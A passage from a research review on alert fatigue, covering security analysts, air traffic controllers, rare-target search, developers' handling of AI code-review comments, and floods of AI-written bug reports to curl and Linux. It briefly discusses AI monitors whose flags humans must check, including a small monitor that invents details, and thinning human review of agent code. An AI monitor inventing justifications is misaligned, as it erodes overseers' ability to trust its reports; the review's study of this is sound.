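In 2013, software at the American retailer Target detected the malware that thieves were using to steal its customers' card data. A security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to one in Minneapolis, which took no action. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) use this case to introduce *99% False Positives*, their study of security analysts, the people who check such alarms. They surveyed 20 security staff and interviewed 21. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and 12 agreed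 that most intrusion-detection systems produce an overwhelming number of alerts.

The 99 per cent in the title is one analyst's figure. Most of those alarms were what analysts called benign triggers, in which the software correctly detected the kind of activity it was built to flag, but the activity was legitimate. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an alarm. The analysts could not turn off the detection rule because it might one day detect a real attack.

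AI agents are adding to these benign triggers. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) presents a security vendor's own data on 16.9 million alerts, of which AI tools and agents triggered about 73,000. The vendor classed 94.1 per cent of those as noise, 5.8 per cent as genuine risks and 0.02 per cent, or about 15, as real attacks. Coding agents open network connections and read stored passwords during ordinary work, much as an intruder would. These alerts rose by 685 per cent between February and June 2026.

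Incentives also increase the number of alerts. Analysts who monitored other companies' networks told Alahmadi and colleagues that they were under pressure to report anything suspicious, because missing an attack could make them look incompetent or lead to fines. Their customers then had to sort through the alarms themselves. However, an earlier interview study found that analysts did not consider false positives a significant problem.

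When Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) had 12 security staff judge real alarms, the staff were right in 83 per cent of their decisions but rarely gave a correct justification. They may have learned which types of alarm are usually harmless, which would work well for familiar alarms but could fail on a new kind of attack.

Most figures on alert backlogs come from vendors that sell products to reduce them. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports on a survey commissioned by one such vendor, Crogl. The average organisation received 4,330 alerts a day, and its team of seven investigated 37 per cent of them. Each person therefore investigated about 230 alerts a day, spending about two minutes on each in an eight-hour day. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, also a vendor survey, gives a median of roughly 100 alerts a day and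 an average of 75 minutes for a thorough investigation, which would allow one person to complete about six a day. The two surveys almost certainly define "alert" or "investigate" differently, so neither is a reliable measure of what a typical team faces.

The claim that many alerts go unread has somewhat wider support. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026), a paper from the training institute SANS, reports that nearly half of alerts go uninvestigated in many organisations. Reducing the number of alerts may not clear a backlog. In a survey by the vendor Vectra AI, reported by Techzine, daily alerts fell from 3,832 in 2024 to 2,992 in 2025, but 63 per cent still went unaddressed.

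### Air traffic controllers and tornado warnings

False alarms don't always make people ignore true ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined 495 alerts warning working controllers that two aircraft might come too close together. Of these, 45 per cent were false, with the share ranging from 28 to 58 per cent across centres. Centres with more false alerts had more alerts that drew no response, but the researchers found no evidence that controllers there ignored true alerts or responded late. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

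The study's data came from five facilities, according to a conference version of the same work, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009). A comparison that small could easily miss a modest effect. False-alarm rates can also be far higher than in this study. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) found that 313 of 315 conflict alerts in one West African airspace were false. Controllers who stay alert when half of their warnings are false might not do so when nearly all are.

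Student pilots reacted differently in Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), where they did a task similar to flying while a display alerted them to nearby aircraft. As false alerts became more common, the students complied with fewer of them and did better at the flying task.

A likely reason for the difference is that controllers already watch the aircraft an alert is about and can check it in seconds, while the student pilots had to take their attention away from another task. Controllers also relied more on the alert, and complied with it less, when a conflict was hard to visualise. This fits the idea that people cope better with false alarms when checking is easy. Controllers also differ from students in training and responsibility, so ease of checking may not be the whole explanation.

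Most tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, and studies of how these affect people conflict. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates. A rise of one standard deviation in that rate, a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths. But Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern states and found that people's estimates of the false-alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate in their county. Those who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to say they would take shelter. Households receive far fewer tornado warnings than the thousands of alerts a clinician sees in a year, so they have less chance to learn how reliable the warnings are.

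### Why people miss rare targets

People can also overlook true alarms because they are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a 2005 experiment in which the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search artificial X-ray images of baggage for weapons and tools. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent, the share of targets that volunteers missed quadrupled. If the same ratio held for flags, a reviewer who wrongly dismissed 5 per cent of correct flags when half of all flags were correct would dismiss 20 per cent of them when one in 100 was correct.

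Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30 per cent of a set of cancers in their ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12 per cent of the same set when cancers were common. The rarity of each type of target matters as well as how often targets appear overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a baggage-screening game in which players found 92 per cent of items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

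Psychologists disagree about why people miss more targets when targets are rare. One account is that people who rarely find anything become quicker to answer "nothing there". Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many misses came from answering too quickly, and that people avoided these misses when they could correct their last response. Another account is that people's minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a T among Ls, with a target in either 10 or 50 per cent of displays, and often asked them whether their minds had been on the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare.

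*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) found that planting known targets among the real cases and giving people feedback reduces these misses. But this may not be the best use of reviewers' time, because *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people check each image.

### What carries over to AI flags

Unlike most of these alarms, AI flags consist of prose that varies from one flag to the next. This variety may not prevent habituation. In the phone experiment, the list of permissions changed from app to app even for the students who always saw the same design, and their rejection rate still fell from 87 to 55 per cent. A code-review agent's comments usually appear in the same place, under the same name and in much the same style, so reviewers could get used to that pattern and stop reading closely, however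 much the wording varies. But a paragraph about the reader's own code is more specific than a short list of permissions, and none of these experiments tested anything like it.

Varied wording could also make repeated findings slower to dismiss. A clinician can recognise a repeated vaccine reminder at a glance and dismiss it. If an AI system describes the same fault twice in different words, the reviewer may have to read both descriptions, and perhaps check the code again, to see that they match. Ancker's 10 per cent figure therefore can't simply be applied to repeated AI findings, where the effect could be smaller or larger.

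The contrast between controllers and student pilots probably does carry over, because it depends on how easily a person can check an alarm. Someone who wrote a small code change can check a flag about as easily as a controller can check an alarm, since they already know the code. An investigator with a million-token transcript of an agent's work has a harder time. A written explanation can shorten the check by pointing to the exact line or action, but only if it is accurate. Invented details like those from the small monitor in Kezendirane's experiment could lead a reviewer to distrust even correct flags. A fluent explanation can also persuade people to accept a flag that is wrong.

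It is also unclear how far distrust of one kind of alert spreads to others. Within each condition of Bliss's experiment, all the alarms were equally reliable, whereas a code-review agent may be very good at finding security faults and poor at judging style. An author who has dismissed 20 pointless style comments might still read a security warning carefully, or might skip everything the agent writes. In the security interviews, analysts said they start with the tools they trust, which suggests that experts learn to treat sources differently.

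When AI flags have low precision, correct flags are rare, so reviewing them resembles searching for rare targets, but the tasks differ. The searches in these experiments took seconds and used images, while checking a flag involves reading and can take minutes or hours. Reviewers can usually return to a flag later, which helped in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, but longer checks also leave more time for the mind to wander. To find out how often reviewers miss correct flags, researchers would have to give them a realistic mix of flags, nearly all of them wrong, for which the researchers already know the right answers.

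## What developers do with AI code-review comments

Code review produces records of how people respond to AI flags in their ordinary work, which the experiments on alarms do not. A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes that others can inspect before it joins the main code. The programmer or an automatic rule picks one or more reviewers, who attach comments to particular lines. The programmer replies and revises, and the reviewers then accept the request, reject it or wait for another round. If they accept it, somebody merges it into the main code. A code-review agent posts its comments alongside those of human reviewers. Public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub keep every comment, reply and later edit, so researchers can study AI flags in bulk and compare them with human comments in the same projects. They can rarely do this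 for AI monitors, whose records mostly stay inside companies.

### How often authors act on comments

Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, looked for 16 popular AI review tools in 178 established repositories and found 22,326 AI comments. To test whether comments led to changes, they kept only English comments that opened a discussion on a pull request that was later merged. This left 4,486 comments from four tools, to which they added 1,166 human comments from the same repositories and period. They used one AI model to classify whether each comment made a specific suggestion, and another to check whether the later code followed it. On 150 comments that people had also labelled, the two models were 91.5 per cent accurate at identifying which had led to a change.

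| Source | Comments | No specific suggestion | Specific suggestion, no clear change | Led to a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-CodeReview | 2,831 | 40.4% | 55.4% | 4.2% |
| code-review-gpt | 773 | 19.7% | 79.4% | 0.9% |
| ai-pr-reviewer | 713 | 22.9% | 57.9% | 19.2% |
| ai-codereviewer | 169 | 5.9% | 87.6% | 6.5% |
| Human reviewers | 1,166 | 19.6% | 20.5% | 60.0% |

Vague comments explain only part of the gap. About 75 per cent of specific human suggestions led to a change, compared with 25 per cent of the best tool's. But a specific suggestion can still be wrong, and the researchers did not check which ones were right. People also tend to comment only when something looks wrong, whereas most of these tools commented on every change, even when nothing was wrong.

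The tools in this analysis ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers newer agents, using 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects up to November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6 per cent of the agents' code suggestions and 56.5 per cent of those from human reviewers. Of the conversations that an agent started, 85 to 87 per cent ended with its first comment. The two studies select comments and define adoption differently, but their figures for human reviewers are close, and the newer agents did no better than the best older tools.

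Companies report higher rates. At OpenAI, as described earlier, authors changed their code after about half of the agent's comments. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), an older study at the appliance maker Beko, found that developers implemented 73.8 per cent of a review bot's comments. After Beko introduced the bot, the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. In one project it rose from 2 hours 48 minutes to 4 hours 38 minutes, but in another it fell from 6 hours 6 minutes to 3 hours 7 minutes. Dealing with the bot's comments may have added time, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as harder changes in the later period.

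Two company studies report developers' opinions of AI reviews rather than acceptance rates. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), expert developers judged AI reviews of ten pieces of the company's code. Their criticisms included that reviews were irrelevant, wrong or too verbose, even though the model had been told to use fewer than 50 words. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) compared two tools at the car-software company WirelessCar, one that presented its review at the start and one that answered questions on request. Developers generally preferred the first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

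Company figures may be higher because employees feel more obliged than volunteers to deal with a comment, or because a company can adapt a tool to its own code. The difference may also come from how each company counts.

### Which comments lead to changes

Sun and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict which suggestions would lead to a change, using 36 features of the comment, the tool, the code and the project. The share of code in a comment was one of the better predictors. Of AI suggestions with no code, 4.2 per cent led to a change, compared with 23.2 per cent of those that were more than about half code. The rate for human suggestions also rose, from 71 to 90 per cent, though this was a proportionally smaller increase. Developers can copy replacement code with little effort, which may explain part of the difference. But tools can also write a replacement more easily when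 a fault is clear and local, so the difference may partly arise because suggestions with code tend to be better findings.

Developers also seem more likely to act on comments about specific lines. The two tools that attached comments to particular lines had action rates of 6.5 and 19.2 per cent, while the two that reviewed a whole file in one comment had rates of 0.9 and 4.2 per cent. The researchers also sampled 30 comments about entire pull requests, and only one had led to even a partial change. The tools differed in more than comment placement, though. The most successful one gave its AI model over 400 words of instructions, including one to avoid generalities, while the most widely used one asked for little more than a brief review.

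The evidence on length is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary lists concise comments among those more likely to lead to changes, but the correlation between a comment's length and its effect on the prediction was only −0.24, and the researchers mainly discuss correlations stronger than 0.3. Length also drops out of the ten most important features when the model covers only AI comments. That model is weak evidence, though, because its accuracy was 91.7 per cent, barely better than the 90.8 per cent it would have achieved by predicting "no change" every time. Only 9.2 per cent of the AI suggestions led to a change.

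Two results that bear on comment volume point in different directions. Some projects ran a tool only on request, for example when somebody added a label to a pull request. With the most widely used tool, 12.8 per cent of the specific suggestions made on request led to a change, compared with 6.8 per cent of those made automatically. Sun and colleagues suggest that large amounts of unrequested feedback make developers less willing to respond. But someone who asks for a review has probably set aside time to read it, and across all four tools the difference was not statistically significant. The second result is that AI suggestions were more likely to lead to a change when the pull request already contained more comment text. People probably write more about changes they care about, which could easily hide any effect of fatigue.

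Developers acted on 5.5 per cent of ChatGPT-CodeReview's specific suggestions when it used GPT-3.5 and 16.4 per cent when it used GPT-4, a better model. This comparison is the closest the study comes to isolating the effect of comment quality, but the projects that chose GPT-4 may have differed in other ways.

Experienced authors acted on AI suggestions less often. The share of suggestions that led to a change fell from 16.1 per cent for authors with the fewest earlier contributions to the project to 3.3 per cent for those with the most. Experienced authors may make fewer mistakes for a tool to find, or they may dismiss its comments more quickly. Replies give little evidence about which explanation is right, because the researchers found only 50 replies to the roughly 4,200 AI comments that hadn't led to a change. In 32 of those 50, the developer defended the existing code.

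### Noise in abandoned pull requests

If most comments are noise, developers might abandon a pull request. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, looked for this in 3,109 pull requests from a collection of work by AI coding agents. They counted a comment as signal if it contained keywords about urgent problems, such as crashes, failed builds and security holes, or about architecture, performance and maintainability. A pull request's signal ratio is the share of its comments that count as signal, so one out of four gives 25 per cent.

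Chowdhury and colleagues calculated this ratio for 98 pull requests that only agents had reviewed and that closed without merging. The ratio was below 30 per cent in 59 of them (60.2 per cent) and at least 80 per cent in 18. They conclude that noise contributes substantially to abandonment. But they did not calculate the ratio for the 127 pull requests that only agents had reviewed and that merged. If those had just as much noise, noise would not explain why the others failed to merge.

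Keywords are also a poor test of whether a comment is useful. A false alarm about security counts as signal, while a correct comment about a mislabelled button may count as noise. GitHub's security-scanning bot was the most common reviewer, commenting on 36 of the 98. Its average signal ratio was 28 per cent, which is surprisingly low for a bot meant mainly to report security problems and suggests that the keywords missed some relevant comments.

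The difference in merge rates is weaker evidence against agents than it looks. Among pull requests that had received comments but no formal verdict, maintainers merged 45.2 per cent of the 281 that only agents had reviewed and 68.4 per cent of the 1,176 that only people had reviewed. But people choose which pull requests to review. A maintainer who wants a change will read it, while one who doesn't may leave it with only a bot's comments until someone closes it. Low interest would then cause both the missing human review and the failure to merge. Merging also isn't always the right outcome, since an agent that exposes a serious fault can stop a bad change, which lowers the merge rate.

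### What reviewers say about AI comments

GitHub's records show that authors rarely reply to AI comments, but not why. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. The table gives the share of survey respondents who encountered each problem at least half the time.

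| Problem | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| AI comments missed important issues | 54% |
| AI comments were too wordy or complex | 53% |
| The author did not engage with AI comments | 45% |
| An AI comment was not worth leaving | 42% |
| There were too many AI comments | 39% |
| An AI comment was inaccurate or incomplete | 35% |
| AI feedback was hard or slow to verify | 28% |
| The author ignored AI comments that deserved a response | 23% |

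People who see authors ignore comments seem to find some of this silence reasonable, since far fewer of them often saw authors ignore comments that deserved a response. The interviews suggest further reasons for it. One developer said that early versions of a review bot were so noisy that people were going to ignore it. Another said that authors who see an AI review assume no person has looked at their code, instead of treating the review as a first pass. Comments can also embarrass the person who runs the tool. One interviewee described an agent that, acting on his behalf, posted many comments of doubtful value on a colleague's pull request.

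More respondents complained about wordy comments than about too many of them, and 26 per cent had used or seen others use instructions to change the comments' length, tone or format. One interviewee had his tool show him comments one at a time because he could not bear to scroll through 15 and decide on them all together. But these changes in presentation came near the bottom when respondents chose the most helpful ways to use AI review. The most popular choice was for developers to run an AI review on their own code before asking a person to review it, which moves the work of checking comments to the person who knows the code. The study collected opinions and did not measure whether any of these practices improved reviews.

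AI review also did not seem to solve the problem of volume. Of respondents, 62 per cent said keeping up with reviews had been difficult over the previous six weeks, and 18 per cent disagreed. Most said AI had made their own reviews better (78 per cent) and faster (68 per cent). But none of four measures of how much people used or encountered AI review was associated with less difficulty keeping up, and people who used it themselves reported slightly more.

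The most likely explanation is that overloaded reviewers turn to AI for help. One interviewee said he had built his review agent because he could otherwise have spent eight hours a day on reviews. A survey taken at a single time can't show how these reviewers would have managed without AI, and only 1 per cent of respondents had no experience of AI review, so there were few people to compare them with. AI tools were also helping authors write more code, which could have used up any time reviewers saved.

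### Human review as the amount of code grows

Among Newman and colleagues' respondents who could remember reviewing code before authors used AI, 47 per cent said they now more often did a less thorough review than they wanted, and 19 per cent said they did so less often. Public records from AI projects are also consistent with shallower reviews. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined merged pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the three quarters up to June 2026.

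By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines of reviewed code had fallen to 36 per cent of its early-2024 level for pull requests with visible signs of AI use and 46 per cent for the rest. The second group probably includes a good deal of AI-written code too, because the researchers could detect AI use only where it left a trace.

People were still reviewing pull requests, however. They consistently reviewed about 80 per cent of those without visible AI use. The share was typically eight percentage points lower for those with visible AI use, but weighting the results by contributor removed this gap. The only clear decline was among 42 accounts that used automation to submit very large numbers of pull requests. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024, but the share later fell below 30 per cent. In repositories that were active throughout,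 it fell only to about 40 per cent.

Reviewers may be writing as many comments as before but spreading them over much more code. The median regular contributor submitted 2.83 times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024. If the amount of reviewed code grew at the same rate, a fall in comments per line to 46 per cent of the earlier level would still mean about 30 per cent more comments in total (2.83 × 0.46 = 1.3). This estimate is rough because the two figures cover different groups, but it is roughly what one would expect if review capacity grew much more slowly than output.

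Comments per line are only a proxy for attention. A reviewer might study a long change closely and leave one comment about its design. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 71 per cent of respondents said their reviews had shifted towards matters such as design and intent, partly because AI catches smaller faults first. Fewer comments per line could therefore reflect less attention or a different kind of attention, and the records can't show which.

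*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular GitHub repositories. Of these, 61.4 per cent had no recorded review, and only 15.9 per cent had any human participation. But in repositories that contained pull requests by both agents and people, people took part in 30.1 per cent of those written by agents and 30.8 per cent of those written by people. Much of the low overall figure therefore reflects which projects receive agents' work, not how people treat it. The figures may also miss maintainers who read a pull request and merge it without leaving a comment.

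In those shared repositories, 26 per cent of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with 2 per cent on pull requests by people. Counting human comments would therefore overstate how much people evaluated the agents' work. Of the pull requests that were reviewed, 8 per cent of those by agents had only human reviewers, compared with 25 per cent of those by people.

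### What the action rate measures

The action rate is the share of flags after which a person changes something, but the change may not fix the problem. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function that should reject zero and negative quantities but accepts −3. The developer first reformats the line, and the fault remains. A second edit rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. A third edit fixes the fault, and a fourth, in another part of the program, brings it back. Anyone who treats a comment as resolved once its line changes would count this one as a success after the first edit.

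Alenezi tested that rule on 441 artificial examples. It wrongly counted as resolved 72.9 per cent of the versions that still contained the fault. He built the examples to include partial and temporary repairs, so this number is weak evidence of how often the rule fails in real projects. Sun and Zhong avoided the crudest form of the error by comparing the later code with what the comment had asked for, but they did not test whether the new code worked. A suggestion that an author adopts can still make the program worse. Code grew more in size and complexity when authors adopted agents' suggestions than when they adopted human ones.

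Nor does a low action rate show that the comments were bad. If π is the precision, a the share of correct comments that people act on and b the share of wrong ones, then

action rate = πa + (1 − π)b

The action rate of 16.6 per cent that Zhong and colleagues measured could reflect inaccurate comments or developers too tired of comments to act on correct ones. If only 20 per cent of an agent's comments are correct, and developers act on 70 per cent of those and 3 per cent of the wrong ones, the action rate is about 16 per cent. If 80 per cent are correct, but tired developers act on only 20 per cent of those and 3 per cent of the wrong ones, it is about 17 per cent. The remedy would be a more accurate agent in the first case, but mainly more attention from developers in the second. Where comments appear can also change the rate while the findings stay the same, as engineers at Facebook saw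 when they moved reports from Infer, a bug-finding program, into code review.

None of these studies varied the number of comments while keeping their quality constant. In practice the two tend to change together, because a tool that comments on everything usually posts a larger share of poor comments. A company could separate them by having one agent rank ten findings for every change, then showing some code authors all ten and others only the top three. If authors shown all ten acted on the top three less often, the extra comments would be the cause. Independent checks of the findings would show whether the ignored comments were correct.

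## Report queues open to anyone with an AI tool

A company that runs its own code-review agent also pays the engineers who read its comments, so it loses money if most of the comments are noise. Many queues lack that check because someone other than the sender has to spend time reading the reports. For example, anyone can report a security hole to an open-source project, and the law requires banks and online platforms to report certain suspected crimes.

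### Why senders report too much

Suppose a report costs c to produce, has a probability π of being correct, and is worth b to its sender if it is correct. The sender gains on average whenever πb is greater than c. The rule that Trębacz and colleagues proposed for comments at OpenAI also subtracts the reader's time, but an outside sender has no reason to do that. With a reward of $500 and $50 of work, a report is worth sending if its chance of being correct is above 10 per cent. If an AI tool cuts the work to $1, the threshold falls to 0.2 per cent. Fear of blame has the same effect, with b as the penalty that the sender avoids.

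The economist Előd Takáts analysed the case where reporters are blamed for what they fail to report in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), using banks' reports of money laundering. In his model, a bank first decides whether to pay to monitor a transaction. If it does, it receives a usually correct signal that the transaction is suspicious or clean. It then decides whether to file a report. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report and decides how hard to investigate. If it uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. The bank faces no penalty for a false report beyond the effort of filing it.

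This example applies the formulas in Takáts's working-paper version (2006) to invented numbers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 transactions are laundering and the bank's signal is right 90 per cent of the time. The bank sees 180 suspicious transactions, half of them laundering, and 820 clean-looking ones, of which ten (1.2 per cent) are laundering. Suppose also that, given the costs of investigation, the government does best to investigate each transaction with a probability equal to its chance of being laundering. If the bank reports only the suspicious transactions, the government investigates half of those and 1.2 per cent of the rest, so it makes 100 investigations and catches 45 launderers. If the bank reports all 1,000, the reports carry no information. The government then spreads its 100 investigations evenly and catches ten launderers, the same number as with no reports.

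The size of the fine determines which of these happens. A clean-looking transaction has a 1.2 per cent chance of being laundering and, if unreported, a 1.2 per cent chance of being investigated. Leaving it unreported therefore carries about a one in 6,700 chance of a fine. If filing a report costs $10, the bank will report everything once the fine exceeds about $67,000. The fine must also be high enough to make monitoring worthwhile. If monitoring costs $10 per transaction, monitoring and reporting together cost $11.80 on average and remove a one in 911 chance of a fine, so the fine must be at least $10,750. Raising the fine from $50,000 to $100,000 would cut the number of launderers caught from 45 to ten.

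Cheaper reporting can do the same damage. If software cuts the cost of filing to $1, the bank will report everything at any fine above about $6,700, but it will not monitor at all unless the fine is at least $9,300, so no fine produces useful reports. A fee of $9 per report would restore the original range of workable fines. Takáts says the government could pay the fees back to the banking industry as a whole, because the fee works by adding a cost to each extra report.

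His model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government then investigates more transactions on its own initiative, so a bank that files no report is more likely to pay the fine.

These results depend on a bank having only two choices for each transaction, to report it or not. If the bank could also credibly tell the government how suspicious each transaction looked, it could report every one without hiding the most suspicious ones. Reports about software often carry a severity rating, which could serve this purpose if senders used it honestly.

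The evidence from banking is mixed. In the United States, fines rose steeply around the turn of the century. The yearly number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions peaked in 1999, though they can fall for many reasons. The agency that receives the reports complained that banks were filing them to protect themselves, whether or not they suspected anything. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that inspections of Italian banks led to more reports, and that the increase was not limited to poor ones. Both findings fit the model, in which pressure helps until it passes a threshold.

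### From false reports to true ones at curl

The open-source program curl transfers data between computers. It has perhaps 30 billion installations, in phones, cars and much else, but only a small team handles its security reports. Until the end of January 2026, the project paid people who found real vulnerabilities. In 2025 it received a growing number of AI-written reports of faults that did not exist. In Christmas week that year, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025*, the team received nine reports and confirmed one. Some of the others took a long time to disprove, and Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads it, thought the week's longest report ran to 736 lines. In a talk covered by the Linux news site LWN, he said that senders labelled every report critical, which made the severity rating useless.

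The project then ended the rewards. It explained that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives" to find and invent problems, in a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. Over the next few months the false reports largely stopped, but the total number of reports kept growing. By April, reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). The team was again confirming 15 or 16 per cent of them as vulnerabilities, roughly the same share as before the AI reports began. In May, Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) reported more than one submission a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

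Ending the bounty may have discouraged people who sent reports only for money, but it probably wasn't the main reason for the improvement. Stenberg asked other projects whether they had seen the same trend, and people from 27 of them, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they had. The poll was informal, but curl's decision is unlikely to explain the same trend in so many other projects. Better AI tools are a more likely cause.

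The change came to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, at about the same time. Willison (2026) reposted an account by Willy Tarreau, who works on the kernel's security list. Reports to the list had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to about ten a week as poor AI reports arrived, and then to between five and ten a day by early 2026. Most were now correct, and the team had brought in more maintainers to handle them. In The Register's *Linux kernel czar says AI bug reports aren't slop anymore* (2026), another senior maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, said that the poor reports had never really worried him. The kernel has many more maintainers than curl to share such work.

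Having more maintainers did not solve the problem. In May the kernel's lead developer, Linus Torvalds, called the security list "almost entirely unmanageable", as GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026) reports. He blamed the flood of AI reports and the many people finding the same faults.

### The work that a correct report creates

A false report only has to be checked, but somebody also has to fix the fault in a correct one. Suppose checking a report takes two hours and dealing with a real fault takes another eight. Ten reports then take 28 hours if one is correct and 68 hours if six are. When more of the reports are correct, each hour of checking finds more real faults, but the total work also increases.

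For each real vulnerability in curl, Stenberg has to judge its severity, write a patch, find out when the fault first appeared, write a public advisory and discuss all of this with the sender and the security team. In May he wrote that this took up almost all his days, and that his wife had for the first time raised concerns about his working hours. Other work suffered too, and in *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026*, Stenberg (2026) apologised for not merging more of the changes contributors had submitted.

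Many reports that identify a real fault overstate its importance. In November 2026 Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source code for security holes, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team accepted five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the last had the problem backwards, so its suggested patch would have created the hole it warned about. Only 11 per cent of the claims were vulnerabilities, but 91 per cent identified a fault of some kind. When Stenberg wrote about the scan, 11 of the bugs were still waiting for a fix.

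AI scans had been much noisier a year earlier. In October 2025, Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*, said that the team had worked through 809 possible issues from two AI tools and that about 15 per cent were real problems. The scans differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, and the 2025 tools had more easy faults left to find. Still, the team's main task with such lists has moved from rejecting false findings to fixing real but minor ones.

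Stenberg says many of the faults AI tools find occur only with odd combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. But the project can't ignore AI reports. In September a researcher at Anthropic used the OSS Scanner to find a flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. It was curl's first high-severity vulnerability since 2023, and the team brought its next release forward by two weeks to fix it.

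### Child-safety tips from online platforms

United States law requires online platforms to report child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports to the police. According to The Washington Times (2026), the law doesn't say what a report must contain, and one without a location or a suspect can be nearly useless. So, much like Takáts's bank, a platform risks breaking the law if it doesn't report, but others do most of the work when a report leads nowhere.

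NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025 and escalated more than 53,000, about one in 400, because they were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger. The others may still have described real abuse. Missing details are better documented than inaccurate reports. The dating app Grindr sent 111,334 reports that year, and 4 per cent included a location, down from 35 per cent a year earlier.

Complaints about the largest platforms are harder to assess. *Meta not helpful on cybercrimes, New Mexico justice official says* (Hughes, 2026) covers court testimony by Benjamin Zwiebel, a sergeant in a state unit that investigates internet crimes against children. NCMEC also described Meta's reporting in a March 2026 letter, and Meta called the description disappointing and said it left out important context. Neither the testimony nor the published totals show how many tips are false, or how many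 came from software without human review.

More pressure to report has also had benefits. According to NCMEC's *The work never stops*, a 2024 law, the REPORT Act, gave the organization a more realistic picture of how many children are trafficked online. In 2023, platforms had sent only 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking. Many of the reports they had not been sending were apparently worth having, as with the Italian banks.

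### Who pays for each remedy

| Remedy | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|
| Fee per report | Senders, including those with correct reports |
| Ending rewards | Senders who relied on the money |
| Bans and public shaming | Maintainers, who have to enforce them |
| Required demonstration of the fault | Senders, though AI has made it cheap |
| Pausing the queue | Users, who wait longer for fixes |
| Handling minor reports in public | Volunteers who help, and users whose software stays exposed |
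| AI triage | Whoever runs it, and users if it dismisses a real fault |

A fee is the most direct remedy, but neither curl nor Linux charges one. Unlike a bank, a volunteer can keep a serious discovery private or publish it. A deposit refunded for correct reports would be fairer. With a $20 deposit, someone who was right 5 per cent of the time would lose an average of $19 per report, and someone right 60 per cent of the time would lose $8. A deposit would do little to reduce the number of correct reports, which is now the larger problem.

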